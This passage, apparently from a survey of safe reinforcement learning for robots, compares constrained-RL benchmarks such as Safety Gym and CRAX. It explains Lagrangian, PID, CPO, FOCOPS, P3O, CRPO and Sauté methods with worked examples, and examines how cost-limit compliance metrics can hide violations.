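| Reach | Reacher, an arm with two links | Any part of the arm crossing a hazard | 4 hazards to 10 |

Height, Lift and Pathway are useful for the question of shared settings because they contain new kinds of constraint, on posture and foot placement. They also produce costs on different scales. In Lift, the cost counts the restricted feet on the floor, so four feet down cost four times as much as one. In Pathway, the cost of a foot in a hazard zone is proportional to

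$$\left(1 - \frac{h}{r}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the foot's distance from the centre of the zone and $r$ is the zone's radius. A foot halfway to the centre costs a quarter as much as a foot at the centre. Tomilin and colleagues use a limit of 25 for all of these.

CRAX's level 1 speed limits match the ones in Safety-Gymnasium to two decimal places for all five robots it lists. Tomilin and colleagues describe these limits as the speed an unconstrained robot reaches, but Safety-Gymnasium's documentation describes the same numbers as half of PPO's top speed. If the documentation is right, level 3 restricts the robot to about a quarter of PPO's top speed.

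Some of the easier tasks hardly test safety. PPO, which ignores cost, met the limit on two of the eight tasks at level 1 (Height and Pathway), one at level 2 and none at level 3. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on seven of the eight level 1 tasks (88%), including the two where PPO also did. Results from levels 2 and 3 are better evidence that a method can control cost.

CRAX's biggest practical advantage is speed. On three tasks shared by both suites, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 simulated steps per second, and CRAX at 340,000 to about a million. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few simulated robots, but it ran out of memory beyond 256. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one graphics processor, would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. This is a large gain for hyperparameter research, where testing the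 same settings across many tasks and seeds is limited mostly by computing time.

Most of the tasks CRAX inherits are harder than the originals, and its scores are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results, according to the CRAX paper. Meeting the cost limit on CRAX's version of Goal therefore does not show that a method would meet it on PointGoal1.

Older suites are narrower in scope. Like Safety Gym, Bullet-Safety-Gym (Sven Gronauer, 2022) has navigation tasks with three-dimensional physics, but it doesn't run on graphics processors. Safe-Control-Gym (2022) lets researchers disturb a robot's inputs, state or physical properties, such as its mass distribution. The newer HASARD (2025) uses a first-person video game to study safe behaviour from images.

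### What the suites leave out

A cost of 0 or 1 doesn't measure how bad an unsafe event is. Ji and colleagues criticised Safety Gym for this, pointing out that knocking a vase away at high speed should cost more than nudging it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a circling task to raise a related problem. Two robots can have similar total costs even though one stays in the unsafe zone for longer at a time. On a real machine, one long stay in a dangerous place could be much worse than several brief ones.

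CRAX's graded costs help, but they measure how far a robot has gone into a zone, not how much damage would result. In most of these tasks, the robot can also keep earning reward after a violation, because a simulated hazard doesn't burn out a motor.

People are also missing. Ray and colleagues gave injury to humans as a main reason for safe learning. They also argued that a cost for hitting a person would apply whatever a robot was building, so a learned cost should transfer between tasks more easily than a learned reward. But Safety Gym contains no people. The closest things to them are gremlins, which are simple moving objects. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite doesn't fully include human-centred safety constraints, which they consider essential where people and AI work together.

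The sensors are also unrealistically good. Safety Gym's standard lidar calculates its readings from the objects' known positions instead of simulating beams of light. It has a separate set of readings for each kind of object, so a robot never confuses a hazard with a vase. Safety Gym also had an optional lidar that traced rays through the scene, and Ji and colleagues list its failure to detect low objects as a bug. Missing a low object is an ordinary danger for a real robot, and its policy would have to handle it.

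Neither Ji and colleagues nor Tomilin and colleagues list sensor faults as a limitation. The camera tasks come closer to real perception, but on five of CRAX's eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even PPO with no constraint to meet. Shared settings that work when the policy knows exactly where every hazard is may not work with cameras.

All of these tasks run in simulation. Ray and colleagues say their tasks are inspired by safety problems in robotics but don't simulate them exactly. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer well to complex real applications, and they leave moving policies from the suite to real robots for future work. In the Go1 experiments, policies that met the cost limit in simulation exceeded it on the real robot, which suggests that this warning is justified.

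Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. The version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors can't simulate certain kinds of collision, which restricts the situations CRAX can represent. They tested only limits on average cost, and they left out algorithms that learn a model of the environment, the approach SOOPER uses to explore safely on real hardware.

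## How do learning algorithms hold cost under a limit?

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so a safe algorithm needs a rule for combining reward, cost and the limit, and each rule has its own hyperparameters. Most of the common rules give cost a weight and adjust it during training. Others restrict the size of each update, penalise cost only above the limit, alternate between raising reward and lowering cost, or add the remaining cost budget to what the robot observes.

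### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method puts the return $J_r$, the cost $J_c$ and the limit $d$ into one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make $L$ as small as possible for any given policy. If the policy's cost is above the limit, raising λ lowers $L$ without bound. If the cost is below the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves $L$ equal to the return. Maximizing $L$ against this opponent therefore means finding the policy with the highest return that meets the limit, which is the original problem.

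In practice, the algorithm keeps a current value of λ and alternates between two steps. The policy step improves the policy's network weights θ for that λ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\nabla J_r - \lambda \nabla J_c),$$

where α is the learning rate. The limit $d$ has dropped out because it is a constant, so it can affect the policy only through λ. In effect, the robot trains on the reward $r - \lambda c$. At λ = 2, one unsafe step cancels two units of reward.

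The multiplier step plays the opponent's part. The derivative of $L$ with respect to λ is $-(J_c - d)$, and a step of size η in the direction that lowers $L$ gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)).$$

The maximum with 0 stops λ from turning negative, which would reward the robot for unsafe steps.

With an adjustable λ, engineers don't have to search for a fixed weight that works, and the range of such weights can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on a circling task with fixed weights. The robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

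### Five updates by hand

Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit is 25 and each round of training changes the episodic cost by 20 × (1 − λ). With no weight on cost (λ = 0), the robot gets faster and more reckless, and its cost rises by 20 per round. At λ = 2 the cost falls by 20, and at λ = 1 it stays the same, so the correct value of λ is 1. Training starts with λ = 0, a step size of η = 0.05 and a measured cost of 45.

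| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | New λ | Cost after the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | −20 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | −20 | 0 | 25 |

At update 3 the cost is exactly at the limit, so λ stays at 2. That is twice the correct value, so the next round pushes the cost down to 5, where the robot gives up return for no benefit. By update 5, λ has fallen back to 0 and the cost is at the limit again. With no penalty, one more round takes the cost back to 45, and the cycle repeats forever.

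The average cost over this cycle's six rounds is exactly 25, so averaging over all of training would show perfect compliance, even though the cost was 45 in a third of the rounds.

A smaller step size doesn't help. With η = 0.02, the cost climbs to 57 before λ is large enough to reduce it, and takes four updates instead of two to come down to the limit. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar delay in the circling task. Their Lagrangian baseline roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then the cost rose faster than λ could adjust. In two tasks with a simple point robot, they also tried starting λ at 1,000, which kept the cost under the limit but could substantially reduce the return.

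Real training is noisier than the example, and something usually damps the swings. Even so, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym tasks tested.

### The PID version

Stooke and colleagues recognised the multiplier update as integral control, a standard technique in engineering. The value of λ is a running total of past violations, so it starts to fall only after the cost has dropped below the limit. Industrial controllers usually add two more terms, and the result is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). Applied to λ, with $\Delta_k = J_c - d$ at update $k$, it gives

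$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big),$$

where $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ is the running total and $\partial_k$ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or 0 if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to 0 recovers the ordinary method, with $K_I$ in the role of η.

The integral gain $K_I$ removes lasting violations. If the cost stays even slightly above the limit, the accumulated excess keeps growing until λ is large enough to bring the cost down to the limit.

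The proportional gain $K_P$ scales the response to the current violation, and that response stops as soon as the violation ends. In the invented example, with $K_P$ = 0.025, the cost goes 45, 35, 20, 17.5, 23.75, 28.1, and the swings die away. With $K_P$ = 0.05, it drops to 25 after one round and stays there. With $K_P$ = 0.1, twice the ideal gain, it cycles through 45, 5 and 25 without settling, which is as bad as having no proportional gain. In a real task, nobody knows the ideal gain beforehand.

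The derivative gain $K_D$ raises λ when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still under the limit. In the original cycle, the cost climbs from 5 to 25 while λ is 0. A derivative gain of 0.05 would set λ to 1 at that point and hold the cost at 25 for another round. Stooke and colleagues showed this effect on PointGoal1 by raising the limit from 10 to 35 after five million steps. With derivative control, the cost rose towards the new limit more gradually and overshot it less.

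They also tested how much $K_I$ matters. On DoggoGoal2, raising $K_I$ made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. A very high value made λ swing between its extremes, so the robot alternated between learning only the task and learning only to be safe. With proportional control added, most oscillations vanished for any $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to about 0.1, a range of three orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that PID control makes $K_I$ easier to choose. But PID control also adds two other gains and settings for smoothing the noisy cost measurements, and the researchers tuned the gains by hand.

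The method also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy is the same but the correct λ is 10 times larger, so all the gains have to grow tenfold as well. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the cost gradient by

$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_r \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert},$$

which gives reward and cost equal influence at λ = 1. They then scaled PointGoal1's rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, and the learning curves were nearly identical.

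### Where the cost estimate comes from

Each of these updates needs an estimate of the current policy's cost. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, collect data with the current policy, update the policy and discard the data. They can estimate $J_c$ by averaging the episodes they have just run, though the average may be rough. Stooke and colleagues collected 13,312 steps per update, or about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) used 2,048 steps per update on its speed-limit tasks, so each change to the multiplier could be based on only two full episodes.

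Off-policy algorithms reuse stored data many times, which makes them attractive for real robots, where every step takes time. But the stored episodes come from older policies, so their average cost can differ greatly from the current policy's. The algorithm has to estimate the current policy's cost some other way, usually with a cost critic.

A cost critic is a neural network that predicts future cost. It learns from the rule that the expected cost from now on equals the cost of this step plus the discounted cost expected from the next state:

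$$Q_c(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')\,],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. If the critic of an off-policy method predicts too little cost, the multiplier falls when it should rise, and no fresh average from the current policy corrects it.

On-policy methods also use cost critics, but to help identify the actions that made an episode unsafe, because the episodic cost shows only that it was unsafe. The cost advantage $A_c(s, a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with the policy's average choice there. The reward advantage $A_r$ is defined in the same way for reward. The policy update makes actions with a high cost advantage less likely.

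Some earlier methods trained one critic on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. Stooke and colleagues used separate critics for reward and cost because $\lambda$ can change quickly, and each change makes a combined critic's predictions out of date.

A discounted cost estimate is not directly comparable with a limit on total episode cost. If unsafe steps are spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, an episodic cost of 25 becomes a discounted cost of about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. Comparing the discounted estimate with a limit of 25 would therefore allow roughly ten times the intended cost.

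### Restricting the size of each update

CPO, the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of keeping a running total. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the new policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[A_r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_c] \le d, \qquad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

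The left side of the cost constraint predicts the new policy's cost from data the old policy collected. The prediction is reliable only if the two policies behave similarly, so the last condition caps $D$, a measure of how much their action choices differ. Researchers call the permitted region a trust region.

Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and $D$ with a quadratic one. A formula then gives the multiplier directly. If no policy inside the trust region can meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers cost. In either case, it then shrinks the step until the update satisfies the constraints on the sampled data.

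Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With their values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the extra term is about 5,600 times ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 200, so the bound is empty as soon as ε passes about 0.035. It explains why small updates are safer but doesn't guarantee compliance in a real training run.

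CPO has no multiplier step size to tune, which Achiam and colleagues present as an advantage, but it does have other settings. On most of their tasks, they added a safety margin to the cost, equal to the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. Another setting controls how much the cost advantage relies on observed costs instead of the critic's predictions. The harder robots needed a value below 1 because, with a value of 1, CPO overestimated how strongly its updates would affect cost and took unsafe steps.

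*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a closely related method, PCPO. PCPO takes an ordinary step towards higher reward, then moves the policy to the nearest point that meets the cost constraint.

FOCOPS, by Zhang, Vuong and Ross, keeps CPO's problem but avoids the approximations that make CPO slow to compute. They first let the new policy be any rule at all, not necessarily one that the neural network can represent. The best such policy then has a simple form:

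$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

(The original notation uses ν for the multiplier λ, and λ for the temperature τ.) Each action becomes more or less likely depending on its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage. For example, at τ = 1.5, the weight of an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1 roughly doubles if λ = 0 and roughly halves if λ = 2.

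FOCOPS then trains the network to match this ideal policy with ordinary gradient steps, leaving out states where the network has already moved too far. Apart from having a cap, the multiplier follows the same rule as in the Lagrangian method, so FOCOPS can in principle oscillate for the same reason. The formula for the ideal policy assumes that the current policy already meets the limit. On a swimming task, the first policy exceeded the limit, but the rising multiplier still brought the cost close to it.

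### Penalties that apply only above the limit

P3O, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty to PPO that disappears when the policy meets the limit. Leaving out PPO's own restrictions on large updates, it minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[A_r] + \kappa \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[A_c] + (1-\gamma)(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

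With a limit of 25, a cost of 45 and γ = 0.99, the last term of P3O's penalty, (1 − γ)(cost − limit), is 0.2, so the penalty is active. At a cost of 20 the term is −0.05, and the penalty applies only if the update would add more than 0.05 in cost. Otherwise, P3O behaves like ordinary PPO.

It helps to switch the penalty off when the constraint is met. In the cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, no fixed weight worked when the penalty was always on, but a penalty of 2 × max(0, sin x − 0.5) puts the minimum at x = 30°, the correct solution for ε = 0.5.

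Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that their penalised update has the same solution as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier. That multiplier isn't known beforehand, and a very large κ is more likely to exceed it, but they also prove that the worst-case error from using the old policy's data grows in proportion to κ.

They offer two solutions. One multiplies κ by a constant factor at each gradient step until it reaches a cap. The other rescales the advantages to a standard range on every task and fixes κ at 20. They report that with rescaling, a single κ generally works well across tasks, and that performance was stable over a wide range of κ values.

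Tuning the penalty factor κ can become necessary again when there are several constraints. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) describes a walking controller trained with a rescaled version of P3O, in which every constraint has its own tunable κ.

*CRPO* (2020) introduced an algorithm that limits cost without a multiplier or a penalty. Before each update, CRPO compares the estimated cost with the limit plus a small tolerance. If the cost is lower, it takes an ordinary step to increase reward. If it is higher, CRPO ignores reward and takes a step to reduce cost. With several constraints, it picks one that the policy violates and reduces the cost for that constraint.

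CRPO keeps no running total, so it can't overshoot the way λ does in the invented example. But with a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 5, it treats costs of 31 and 300 alike. The tolerance also relaxes the limit slightly, since a policy with a cost of 29 would count as safe. An engineer who needs a true limit of 25 would have to give the algorithm a lower one.

### A cost budget that the robot can observe

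In all the methods so far, the policy has no information about how much cost the current episode has already used. A robot that has spent 24 of its 25 units acts exactly like one that has spent none. *Saute RL* (2022) changes this by adding the remaining budget to the observation. Without discounting, the budget $z$ starts at 1 and shrinks with each cost:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}.$$

With a limit of 25, each unsafe step uses 4% of the budget. The robot earns its normal reward while the remaining budget $z$ is at least 0, and a fixed negative reward when $z$ is below 0. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this modified task, and the policy can learn to take a shortcut through a hazard early on and avoid hazards when little budget remains.

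Sauté aims to meet the stricter kind of limit, which applies to every episode. In a test where a simulated car drove to goals, its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of episodes had no cost. PID-Lagrangian's average cost was 13.72, but its 99th-percentile cost was 83.

Sauté has no multiplier to oscillate, but someone has to choose the size of the negative reward. The policy also still needs the remaining budget as an input after training, so a real robot must measure its own cost as it works. This is easy when the cost depends on joint positions but much harder when it depends on something like brushing against a fragile object.

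A safety layer sits between the policy and the motors. It checks whether each action the policy proposes would lead to an unsafe state and, if so, replaces it with a similar safe one. Ray and colleagues cite 2018 work by Dalal and others on learning such corrections. The layer has to predict what an action will do before the robot takes it, so it usually needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, either from equations or learned from data. The Lagrangian family and the other methods above need no such model, which is one reason they are easier to apply to a new robot.

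### The settings each method adds

The defaults in the table come mostly from the original papers, but other papers sometimes use different values. For PPO-Lagrangian, Zhang, Vuong and Ross used a multiplier step size of 0.01 and started the multiplier at 0, while Zhang, Shen and colleagues used 0.05 and started at 1. The effect of a step size also depends on the units of cost and reward, so the same value can have different effects in two implementations.

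Researchers also disagree about how sensitive FOCOPS is to its hyperparameters. Zhang, Vuong and Ross call it largely insensitive to its temperature and its cap on the multiplier. On their speed-limit tasks, temperatures other than the best one, 1.5, performed 7.4% worse on average, and removing the cap lowered performance by only 0.3%. Zhang, Shen and colleagues, who compared FOCOPS with their own method, report that the temperature greatly affects final performance. The original paper also used different settings for different tasks, with a temperature of 1.5 on the speed-limit tasks, and a temperature of 1.0 and a trust region twice as large on the circling tasks.

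| Algorithm | Setting | Common value | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | Step size η | 0.01 to 0.05 | λ lags behind, so violations last longer | λ overcorrects and return falls |
| Lagrangian | Starting λ | 0 or 1 | Violations early in training | Little return, especially early on |
| PID-Lagrangian | $K_P$ | 0.1 to 1 | Oscillations remain | λ follows noise in the measured cost |
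| PID-Lagrangian | $K_I$ | 0.001 to 0.01 | Lasting violations fade slowly | λ jumps between extremes and return falls |
| PID-Lagrangian | $K_D$ | Tuned by hand | Cost overshoots the limit | λ reacts to noise and may become unstable |
| CPO | Trust region δ | 0.01 | Slow learning | Approximations fail and updates break the limit |
| FOCOPS | Temperature τ | 1.5 | Abrupt changes of policy | Advantages barely change the policy |
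| FOCOPS | Cap on λ | 2 | λ can't grow enough to enforce the limit | Little effect in the original tests |
| FOCOPS | Step size for λ | 0.01 | As for the Lagrangian method | As for the Lagrangian method |
| P3O | Penalty weight κ | 20, with rescaled advantages | Breaking the limit still pays | Larger approximation errors and worse performance |
| CRPO | Tolerance | Small compared with $d$ | Noise triggers needless cost-reducing steps | Cost settles above the limit |
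| Sauté | Negative reward once the budget is gone | Depends on the scale of the reward | Overspending can still pay | Overly cautious behaviour |

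## How is compliance scored and reported?

To judge whether a robot met its cost limit, researchers reduce the millions of costs recorded in a training run to a few summary measures. The same policy can pass on one measure and fail on another. Most measures in use are based on the protocol released with Safety Gym.

### The Safety Gym protocol

Ray and colleagues track the average return $J_r$ and the average episodic cost $J_c$ throughout training. They add the cost rate,

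$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost over all of training}}{\text{number of training steps}}.$$

The final value of $J_c$ shows whether the finished policy meets the limit $d$. The cost rate $\rho_c$ covers the whole training run, including every accident. If an episode lasts $T$ steps, the average training episode met the limit when $\rho_c T \le d$. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

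The cost rate is a debatable choice, because one could instead count only the cost above the limit. The argument for counting all of it is that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. Dividing total cost by the number of steps also makes runs of different lengths comparable, though in a very long run the average can hide a bad start. A run with large swings in cost can also have the same cost rate as a steady one.

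The invented Lagrangian example is a case of this, because its cost averaged exactly 25 while swinging between 5 and 45. Tomilin and colleagues use a measure that would catch it, the cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,S}\int_0^{S} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\, 0\big)\,dt,$$

where $S$ is the length of training in steps and $\hat{C}(t)$ is the policy's episodic cost when tested after $t$ steps. It is the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit, and rounds below the limit can't offset rounds above it. In the cycle, the cost is 20 over the limit in two rounds out of six, so the score is about 0.27.

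On CRAX's easiest Humanoid speed-limit task, three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues scored by cumulative violation went over the limit during training, though all four were under it at the end. But cumulative violation is calculated from test episodes run at intervals. Ray and colleagues wanted the cost rate to measure everything the robot did, and it is still the better record of accidents for a robot that learns on real hardware.

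Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it, regardless of return. Between two policies that meet the limit after equally long training, one is better if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and strictly better on one. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither ranks above the other.

Under this ranking, a policy that does the task well at a cost of 25.1, just over the limit of 25, ranks below a robot that never moves. In the paper's own results, PPO-Lagrangian was close to the second case. Averaged over the six Doggo tasks, it came close to the limit but earned 0% of unconstrained PPO's return.

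### A 12% overshoot that scores 0.024

For comparisons across many tasks, Ray and colleagues divide each result by what unconstrained PPO got on the same task. The normalised violation is

$$\bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\epsilon,\; J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-6}.$$

A policy within the limit scores 0, and a policy that overshoots by as much as PPO scores 1. Each training run gets its own score before averaging, which is useful because runs under the limit can't offset runs over it. For example, if the limit is 25 and three seeds end with costs of 20, 25 and 30, their average cost meets the limit, but the third run's excess still counts towards the violation.

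The denominator causes trouble, though. Suppose a policy has a cost of 28 against a limit of 25, an overshoot of 12%. If PPO's cost on that task is 150, the score is 3/125, or 0.024. The same 12% overshoot scores very differently on other tasks:

| Unconstrained PPO's episodic cost | Normalised violation of a policy that costs 28 |
|---|---|
| 943.6 (AntVelocity) | 0.003 |
| 150 | 0.024 |
| 48.2 (PointGoal1) | 0.129 |
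| Anything up to 25 | 3,000,000 |

The further PPO exceeds the limit on a task, the smaller the other methods' violations look. The last row shows the formula's result when PPO already meets the limit, which leaves only $\epsilon$ in the denominator. PPO met the limit on two of CRAX's eight easiest tasks, so one small violation by another method on either task would dominate an average over the whole benchmark.

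A score like 0.024 is easy to take for noise. Ray and colleagues reported an average of 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian over all 18 constrained tasks, and wrote that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints". If PPO's cost were 150 everywhere, 0.026 could mean a cost of about 28 on every task. It could also mean perfect compliance on 17 tasks and a cost of about 84 on the last one. The average is the same in both cases. (CPO's score of 0.593 leaves less room for doubt.)

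### Dividing by the limit

Normalised cost, $J_c/d$, is simpler, and Ji and colleagues report it. A cost of 28 against a limit of 25 gives 1.12 on every task. An engineer who set the limit can interpret the ratio without knowing how PPO behaves. It is undefined when the limit is zero, which is one reason research on hard constraints needs other measures.

Some robots have several limits at once. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, study offline learning, in which the algorithm trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes and never tries anything out. Their simulated robots have up to three separate limits, on collisions or leaving the permitted area, on going too fast and on going too slowly. They score a policy by its worst ratio,

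$$\text{Cost-N} = \max_i \frac{C^i}{\kappa^i},$$

where $C^i$ is the episodic cost of the $i$-th kind and $\kappa^i$ is its limit. The policy complies if the result is at most 1. A policy with ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2 therefore scores 1.2 and fails. The average of the three is 0.73, which looks fine.

Offline studies also often test several values of the same limit, since some of their models take the limit as an input and need no retraining when it changes. A common summary is the average normalised cost over these limits, which can hide a violation that the worst ratio would show. For example, a hypothetical policy that ignores its limit and always has a cost of 17 would have normalised costs of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.99, so the policy passes even though it exceeded the tightest limit by 70%.

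The average also depends on which limits are tested. Ni and colleagues measured how far each new combination of limits was from those covered by the recorded data. The older methods they tested exceeded the limits by more as this distance grew. Testing only combinations close to the data would have missed most of this increase.

### Counting tasks and counting episodes

Tomilin and colleagues instead report the share of CRAX's eight tasks on which a method's average cost is below 25. This is the most direct measure of whether one method can comply on every task, but it doesn't show how far a method exceeds the limit, since costs of 26 and 900 count the same.

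Tomilin and colleagues also count wins, meaning tasks on which a method earned the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. The two counts can rank methods differently. Over the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, P3O had the most wins, with eight, but met the limit in only 17. PPO-Lagrangian won two and met the limit in 23, so it would be the better choice for someone whose priority is keeping a robot within its limit.

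Episodes can be counted as well. *SB-TRPO*, whose algorithm aims for no unsafe steps at all, uses two measures over $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$ and costs $C_i$:

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$ is 1 for an episode with no cost and 0 otherwise. Safety probability is thus the share of episodes without a single unsafe step, and safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as a return of zero. These are some of the results on PointGoal2, where every method except SB-TRPO trained with a limit of 0:

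| Method | Return | Average episodic cost | Zero-cost episodes | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |

SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 is below the usual limit of 25, yet nearly a third of its episodes contained a violation. TRPO-Lagrangian had almost the same average cost, but spread over fewer episodes. Dividing the average cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives a cost per unsafe episode of about 56 for SB-TRPO and 81 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

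Safe reward, which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero, can be misleading. FOCOPS has the highest safe reward in the table even though two thirds of its episodes were unsafe, because it earned so much in the remaining third. The paper therefore ignores a method's safe reward if fewer than half of its episodes were safe. When returns are negative, violations can raise safe reward. CPO's average return was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3 because violations replaced some negative returns with zero.

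### How long a violation lasts

None of these measures separates 20 unsafe steps in a row from 20 scattered through an episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes one that does, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. It scores the training process and not the final policy:

1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. In each episode of that part, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
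3. The algorithm collects episodes in batches between updates. For each batch, keep the largest of these values.
4. Keep only the highest share of the batch values. The paper's tables keep the top 10%.
5. Average what is left.

The result ranges from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that in the worst batches the robot was continuously unsafe for half an episode.

The paper tested EMCC on several tasks, including a small circle-shaped one with episodes of at most 50 steps. On the hardest version of that task, CPO and WCSAC (an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes) had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. On Safety-Gymnasium's PointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian had about half the cost rate of SAC-Lag, an off-policy Lagrangian method, but late in training its longest violations lasted nearly three times as long.

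A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. On the harder circle tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive through the forbidden zone by the shortest route. The crossing took about nine steps, so its EMCC was under 0.2, among the lowest in the test, but its episodic cost was 9, over the limit of 5. For this reason, the paper recommends reading EMCC alongside the average cost.

The scores are probably also biased by algorithm type. The on-policy methods in these tests collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, and the off-policy methods collected only one. The largest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value, so on-policy methods would get higher scores even if every robot behaved identically.

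EMCC does handle episodes that end early well. When the one-legged Hopper falls, the episode ends and no more cost is counted. A robot that exceeds its speed limit on all of the 20 steps before it falls has an episodic cost of only 20, which meets a limit of 25. Early in training on Hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episodic cost than another method, SAC-LB, but much shorter episodes. Because EMCC divides by episode length, its scores were 0.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.76 for SAC-LB.

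### Two policies with the same average

Suppose two policies run in episodes of 1,000 steps and both earn a return of 20 in every episode. Policy A has a cost of 24 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 95 episodes out of 100 and 480 in the other five, so both average 24. The unsafe steps within an episode are consecutive.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
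| Average episodic cost | 24 | 24 | Neither |
| Normalised cost, limit 25 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Neither |
| Normalised violation | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Episodes within the limit | 100% | 95% | A |
| Zero-cost episodes | 0% | 95% | B |
| Safe reward | 0 | 19 | B |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 24 | 480 | A |
| Longest unsafe run, as a share of the episode | 0.024 | 0.48 | A |

Which policy is safer depends on what the cost records. If an unsafe step means touching a person, B is far better, because it touches someone in 5% of episodes and A does in every episode. If it means running a motor too hot, A's 24 steps may do no harm, while B's 480 could burn the motor out. No single measure settles which policy is safer, and readers can't tell A from B if a paper reports only the average cost.

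Policy B's cost is also hard to measure. If a researcher tests the policy on 20 episodes, there is a 36% chance that none is bad, and the measured cost is 0. There is a 38% chance of exactly one bad episode, which makes the measured cost 24. In the remaining 26% of cases, the measured cost is at least 48 and the policy fails. It takes 59 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad episode.

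### Averaging over tasks and seeds

Averaging normalised cost over tasks can hide violations, just as averaging it over limits can. A method with a normalised cost of 0.5 on nine tasks and 5.0 on the tenth averages 0.95, which is below the limit of 1, even though the robot is unsafe five times as often as the limit allows on the tenth task. That one violation disproves a claim that the same configuration works on every task, so a paper making this claim has to report the cost for each task.

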